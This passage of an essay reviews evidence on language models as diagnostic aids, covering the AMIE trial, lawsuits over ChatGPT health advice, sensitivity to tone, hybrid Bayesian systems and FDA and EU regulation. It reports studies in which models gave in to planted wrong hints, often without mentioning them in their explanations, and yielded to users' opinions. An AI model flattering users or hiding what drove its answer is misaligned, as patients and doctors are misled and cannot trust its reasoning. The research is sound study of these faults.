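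Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation, and 98 of those went on to their appointment. No supervisor had to stop a conversation on the preset grounds, but supervisors did step in to clarify or correct. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the version published in *The Lancet* in October records one invented statement by AMIE and five conversations to which a supervisor added clinical information. A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer on the list had made the patient anxious.

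The absence of stops is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If one conversation in 33 called for a stop, 100 conversations would still pass without one about one time in 20. The researchers also excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already decided that nobody in the study needed emergency care. The study therefore did not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency and send the patient to hospital, the central question in the argument over ChatGPT Health. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, spoke English as their main language and owned a computer.

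Three doctors reviewed the patients' records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. It was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and in the top seven in 90%. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher for these patients, but it was still high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so any influence of the list on the clinicians cannot explain most of the result.

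Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the patients' doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only its conversations with the patients, while their doctors had the transcripts, had examined the patients and could read their records. Similar ratings for diagnosis and safety are impressive given that AMIE had less information, but they don't show whether it added anything to what the doctors would have concluded without it.

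In surveys completed after reading the transcript, doctors called it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and doctors who were interviewed said visits shifted from collecting facts to checking them. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) rightly stresses that there was no comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell whether these patients got a correct diagnosis sooner, or had fewer needless tests, than they would have otherwise. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that the close supervision also makes it unclear how safe the approach would be without it. Every conversation took up a doctor's time, and no service with millions of users could provide that much supervision.

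### Lawsuits over medical advice

Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health without supervision, and Tanatarova describes two lawsuits against OpenAI by users or their families. In July 2026 a Florida man named Winters sued after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed a wrongful-death suit, *Wan v. OpenAI*, which also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The woman died after gradually reducing her medication, and her family alleges that the chatbot had given her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

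These allegations give one side's account. To decide whether the advice caused the harm, a court would need to know what each person told the chatbot, what it answered, and what they would have done without it. The last is the hardest to establish. Someone who wants to stop taking a drug may look for support until they find it, and people with a clot in the lung sometimes put off treatment without consulting anyone. The survey by Schiff and colleagues found that doctors also miss these clots, often because they do not think of them.

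Even a proven case can't establish how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody has counted the similar conversations that ended well or helped. People whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital in time have no reason to sue. Harm from false reassurance may go unreported, as with Babylon, so lawsuits can also understate the harm.

A single case can still show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened. Chatbot cases can be easier to investigate than telephone calls or visits to a doctor, because the whole conversation may survive in writing. An investigator could check whether the user mentioned the decisive symptom, whether the chatbot asked about it and whether a warning appeared. Researchers could then send the same messages to newer models.

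Cases also matter because trials are too small to detect rare harms. Suppose one in every million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week is seriously harmed by following its advice. At 300 million users, that would be 300 people a week, yet a trial the size of the one in Oxford would almost certainly include none of them.

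## Whether free text and conversation make diagnostic software safer

Language models addressed the two most common complaints about the older programs, that describing a case took too long and that the program recognised only its own terms. This doesn't necessarily make patients safer. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoBayes* that the older programs reasoned well and failed because of their rigid input, whereas language models have a good interface but lack proper probabilistic reasoning. The opposing view is that rigid input was itself a fault of reasoning, because it left out facts that can decide a case.

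### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning will overrule the formula and be right. Nobody could include every such event in the formula beforehand.

In medicine, a detail that a program's developers did not anticipate can often change the diagnosis. For example, a woman might mention that her headaches lift when she is at work and that her cat has been unusually sleepy, which together suggest carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. An older program's dictionary would include headaches but probably not a sleepy cat. A language model can use both details, because its training text covers far more than medicine. A real case of this kind was the man in Microsoft's test who had drunk hand sanitiser on a hospital ward.

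Meehl drew a more cautious lesson. Most of his book argued that formulas predict at least as well as experts, and in 1989 he and two colleagues wrote that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions like the broken leg. A program that can use any detail can likewise be misled by irrelevant ones. When researchers added irrelevant statements to questions from the American medical licensing examination, language models' accuracy fell by up to 17.9% (*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025)). Real notes contain many irrelevant details, and software that writes notes by listening to the consultation adds more.

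Hager and colleagues tested early language models on 2,400 real patient cases and found that performance depended on how much information the models received and in what order, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. OpenAI's o1 later outscored two senior doctors on unedited emergency notes, so newer models seem to handle messy notes better than the earlier test suggests.

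### Typing errors and tone of voice

Patients with the same illness write about it differently. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed patients' messages but not the illness they described, then asked language models for treatment advice. The changes included typing errors, extra white space, missing references to gender, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language, according to Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The models' recommendations shifted by 7% to 9% on average (reported in Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, *This Treatment Works, Right?*, 2026).

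Doctors may also respond to tone, so it matters whether they respond as much as language models do. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five language models on whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the cases to switch or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone anxious or colourful. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version.

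GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the physicians on the original cases, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the cases were rewritten in a colourful tone. Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, fell by 16 points, while the physicians' accuracy fell much less. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting a case often made this worse.

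A rewrite can accidentally change the medicine, since a patient who describes pain vividly may seem more ill. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases, a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2 and Google's MedGemma only 1.3. The physicians gained 0.8, but this means little because the researchers had picked the cases for the physicians' consistency. The differences between models suggest that some are much more sensitive to tone than others, and that this fault is not an unavoidable result of accepting free text. All five models are older than the ones most people now use.

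*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reached a milder conclusion. The study added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, in 270 combinations of model, task and amount of damage. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 56% of the combinations, and fell below half its original level in about 6%. Deleting words reduced performance most. None of the tasks was diagnosis (one was judging the mood of tweets), so the results are only modest evidence that a patient's spelling matters less than what the patient leaves out.

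Tone cannot affect DXplain because its users have no way to enter it. This means the program cannot take account of a patient's alarm, which is sometimes the best warning available. Wording could also affect the older software for the public. A language model would be unlikely to make the mistake that the decision tree for chest pain made with the word "pressure".

### Agreeing with the user

Conversation also lets users give their own opinion. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put 100 medical examination questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. When they added a line pointing to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", GPT-5 chose the wrong option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%.

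A hint in that form seems to come from whoever set the question, so a sensible student might follow it too. A patient's guess has less authority, so these rates probably overstate the everyday problem. How firmly the user states an opinion also matters. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 became less accurate when a question presented someone else's wrong opinion as definite, and the paper advises users to phrase such opinions tentatively.

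Yun and colleagues tested for a subtler version of the fault. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. Both questions should get the same account of the trials, but the opposite wordings led to conflicting accounts somewhat more often than two runs of the same wording did. This difference grew in a scripted conversation in which the user cited a friend's experience, asked for confirmation, and then thanked the model for advice it might not have given. Yun and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

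Doctors who consult a model for a second opinion can have the same problem, as Everett's trial suggested when GPT-4's analysis shifted towards the doctor's own answer. An older program has no place to type an opinion, but a doctor who already suspects a heart attack can still bias it by entering only the findings that fit that diagnosis.

A model must sometimes change its answer. If it kept its first diagnosis after the user reported a new symptom, it would be as rigid as INTERNIST-1. But new facts and confident opinions both reach the model as sentences from the user, which can make them hard to distinguish.

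### Reasons given and reasons used

The findings DXplain displays in support of a diagnosis are its actual inputs, so its explanation is accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. A language model's explanation is often easier to read, and the doctor can ask about any point in it, but the explanation may leave out what produced the answer.

The experiment with hints gives the clearest evidence of this, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint. A doctor reading the other explanations would have found a medical argument for an option the model had picked because of one line in the question. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, cites similar results from outside medicine, including some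 without a planted misleading cue.

Other researchers remove one stated reason at a time and check whether the answer changes. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 examination questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. When they deleted each concept from the question and asked again, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on the steps in models' written reasoning, and about 10% of the deletions had an effect.

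These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, as the Leeds program's worked example of appendicitis shows. A patient with all three findings had odds of 18 in favour of appendicitis. Without the moving pain, the odds are 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 4.5, still a probability of 82%, and removing either of the other findings instead leaves them at 6. Appendicitis stays at the top each time, so by this test none of the three findings would count as having driven the answer, although the program used them all. Clear cases tend to have more evidence than they need, which may explain what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox, that deletions changed correct answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%).

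One proposed substitute for the model's own account is a separate score for how well the case supports each diagnosis. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) gave a second, small model the text of each of 392 published cases, followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and measured how predictable each suggested disease was as the next words. Correct suggestions usually scored better than the average wrong one on the same list, but the score could not reliably separate them from the best-scoring wrong one. A randomly chosen correct suggestion scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. The score also depends on how common a disease's name is in ordinary text, so it doesn't only measure how well the case supports the diagnosis.

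### How explanations affected radiologists

An explanation can help a doctor even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, as long as the doctor can check what it says about the patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, whose mistakes they left in.

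| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over those working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% first, 80% in the top five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

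The last column gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was also wrong. The weak result for the five-item list counts against the idea that a longer list of possibilities protects against automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others, whereas a chain of reasoning gives them specific claims to check against the scan.

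Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned that way. In the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning scored 94.0% and those with the list scored 95.8%. The rate at which radiologists accepted wrong step-by-step advice is based on only four cases, and some radiologists might have made the same mistake unaided. GPT-4 working alone also beat every group. The experiment therefore supports asking a model to reason before it answers more strongly than it supports the idea that reading the reasoning helps doctors catch errors. In Chanda's trial, citations that seemed to fit made doctors more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

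### Asking the same question twice

Feldman and colleagues list lack of repeatability among the worst features of language models. In the study by Yun and colleagues, two answers to the identical question agreed about what the trials had found only 76.2% of the time. Rewording the question from positive to negative lowered agreement only slightly, to 72.0%. Another language model judged the agreement and counted "uncertain" and "higher" as different answers, so some of the disagreements may have been slight.

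Models give more stable answers when they choose between fixed options. Bolla and colleagues asked each examination question ten times, and the six models gave a consistent answer 73% to 96% of the time. Rewording the question changed answers more often, and the weakest model kept its answer under only 49% of the rewordings. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, but switched to a different chromosome fault for one of three rewordings that preserved the facts.

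A fixed program gives the same answer every time, so its developers can reproduce a fault, find the cause and confirm the repair. Consistent answers can still be poor, as with the symptom checker iTriage, which sent everyone to emergency care. A language model's answers vary, so users can ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning. But Bolla and colleagues found that the most consistent answers were those whose stated reasons mattered least, so agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound.

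A fixed program also has clear limits. The Leeds program covered seven conditions, and a tester could check each of them. A language model will answer a question about any disease in almost any language, and nobody can list every question it might receive. Defenders of language models can reply that this breadth is worth having and that researchers can test these models on a scale that was impossible before. Miller's team tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases, while Gourabathina and colleagues collected 226,191 model responses.

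Large tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. If a model answered 3,000 varied cases without one dangerous reply, its true rate of dangerous replies would probably be below one in 1,000 for cases like those. The result would hold only for that version of the model, and companies replace their models every few months, so the test would have to be repeated each time. Rerunning 3,000 written cases takes little work, but tests without human users failed to predict the results of the Oxford trial, so real use has to be monitored too. Penda could monitor it because its software recorded which alerts appeared and what the officers did next.

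### More use, more good and more harm

Doctors and patients now consult diagnostic software far more than they ever consulted QMR or Isabel. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, German doctors training as general practitioners described working out their own list of diagnoses and then asking a language model what they had missed. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". In the trial in Pakistan, however, 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from planted errors, which is a reason to doubt that people can tell when a model is persuading them.

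Greater use multiplies both the benefits and the harms. At the rates that reviewers found for the first version of Penda's tool, 100,000 visits would bring about 8,000 useful corrections and 4,600 potentially harmful changes. If doctors opened a program with identical advice in only one visit out of 100, the totals would be 80 and 46. The widely used tool does far more good on balance, but it also harms far more people, and those are different people from the ones it helps.

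The errors of a popular model are also less independent than those of many separate doctors. If one doctor believes that a patient who can speak in full sentences cannot be in danger from asthma, only that doctor's patients are affected. The same mistake in a model affects everyone who describes such an attack to it. An update can introduce the mistake everywhere overnight, but an update can also correct it everywhere, which no one can do with a mistaken belief among doctors.

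### Putting a language model in front of a calculating program

Several groups propose that a language model read the notes or talk to the patient and turn what it learns into coded findings, from which a separate program would calculate the probabilities. Feldman and colleagues, who favour this approach for DXplain, also suggest that each program could check the other. A language model's reasons for a diagnosis that DXplain missed could expose gaps in DXplain's profiles, and DXplain's list could prompt the language model to reconsider.

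MoBayes, built by Kesmen and colleagues, is a strict version of the idea. The language model, which has no access to the disease probabilities, converts each reply from the patient into a finding, a value and a rough level of confidence. A Bayesian program then updates the probability of every disease in its table and chooses the question whose answer should be most informative, as Iliad did. The program names a disease once the disease's probability passes a threshold the clinic sets, and gives no diagnosis if no disease reaches it within a fixed number of questions.

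A hesitant answer is weaker evidence than a definite one. Suppose 80% of people with flu and 20% of people with a cold have a fever, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a patient only thinks she had a fever, the program might average each figure with a neutral 50%, which gives 65% and 35% and lowers the ratio to about 1.9.

Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on simulated patients, using 50 cases from a synthetic collection covering 49 diseases. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, named the right disease in 78% of cases when attached to the Bayesian program. The much larger GPT-5.4, on its own, did so in 60%. When the simulated patients were distrustful, confused or overanxious, the results for GPT-5.4 dropped sharply, while those for MoBayes hardly changed.

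The test favoured MoBayes, much as the 1971 test favoured the Leeds program, because the MoBayes table came from about a million records in the same synthetic collection as the test patients. When the researchers filled the table from a large language model's own knowledge instead, MoBayes only matched that model's accuracy on the cases where it gave a diagnosis, at about a tenth of the cost per token. MoBayes also treats findings as independent, which makes it overconfident, and it cannot name a disease that is not in its table or use facts that patients volunteer. If a patient answers a question about fever and adds that her cat is sleepy, MoBayes uses only the answer about fever and misses a detail that could change the diagnosis.

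*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) applies a similar design, called ClaMPAPP, to children with suspected appendicitis. A small language model, Llama 3.1, extracts symptoms, blood results and ultrasound measurements. Simple rules then discard impossible values, such as a temperature of 50°C. A statistical model trained on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, makes the prediction. Bateni and Abdolali tested the system on other children from Regensburg and on 301 from Düsseldorf.

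| | Regensburg: missed, of 86 with appendicitis | Regensburg: false alarms, of 116 without | Düsseldorf: missed, of 230 with appendicitis | Düsseldorf: false alarms, of 71 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

ClaMPAPP missed appendicitis in far fewer children than GPT-5.5 did at both hospitals. But its false alarms rose from a quarter of the children without appendicitis in Regensburg to three-fifths in Düsseldorf. The Leeds program had the same problem when it moved. Most of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, so even a high false-alarm rate affected relatively few of the children there. In an emergency department where only 100 of 1,000 children had appendicitis, the Düsseldorf rates imply that ClaMPAPP would miss about seven cases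 and raise 545 false alarms, while GPT-5.5 would miss 34 and raise 127. Which is better depends on how a hospital weighs a burst appendix against an unnecessary scan or a night under observation. Bateni and Abdolali did not test whether GPT-5.5 would miss fewer cases if told to be more cautious.

Two features of the test make the result less convincing. The researchers generated the narratives from the hospitals' data tables instead of using real notes, so each narrative contained the items that ClaMPAPP was looking for and no unexpected ones. The items also include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Stays are likely to be longer after an operation, so a model trained on past patients could learn to use their length as a clue.

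Even under these conditions, extracting the findings reduced accuracy. The statistical model was right in 89.5% of the Regensburg test cases when it received the values straight from the tables, and in 85.1% when Llama extracted them from the narratives. But a doctor can check a list of extracted findings against the patient faster than they could check a page of reasoning. The design suits a well-defined question with good local data. For an open question, such as what might explain a patient's odd collection of complaints, it lacks the breadth that makes language models useful, unless the doctor also consults one directly.

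### Where regulators draw the line

In American law, whether diagnostic software needs regulatory review depends partly on whether doctors can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets several conditions. One is that it does not analyse medical images. Another is that professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. DXplain easily meets this condition because it lists supporting findings.

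A language model's written reasons let a doctor check claims about the patient and the disease, which is arguably what the law requires. But in its guidance, the FDA also expects developers to describe in plain language the software's logic and the data behind it. A language model's developer can describe how the model was trained and tested, but cannot explain the logic behind a particular diagnosis.

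The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The older rule was based on the assumption that a list leaves the doctor more room to judge, and the radiology experiment gives some reason to doubt that. The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions, such as a stroke alarm, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the software's output.

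This exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives patients a diagnosis can count as a device even if it shows the same list as an exempt program for doctors. However, the FDA has long chosen not to enforce device rules against low-risk products, including apps that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. General chatbots are harder to classify because their legal status depends on the maker's intended use. OpenAI says that its health service is not for diagnosis or treatment, but many users ask it mostly about diagnosis and treatment.

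The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes no comparable exception for software that professionals can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a Class IIa device, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess devices in these classes before they go on sale, whereas Babylon certified its own chatbot. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such devices as high-risk, which will add duties to keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

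Whether the European device rules apply also depends on the purpose the maker declares. A company that sells a program for diagnosing appendicitis has to justify it to an assessor, while a general chatbot that answers the same question for far more people can stay outside the rules as long as its maker does not present it as a medical product.
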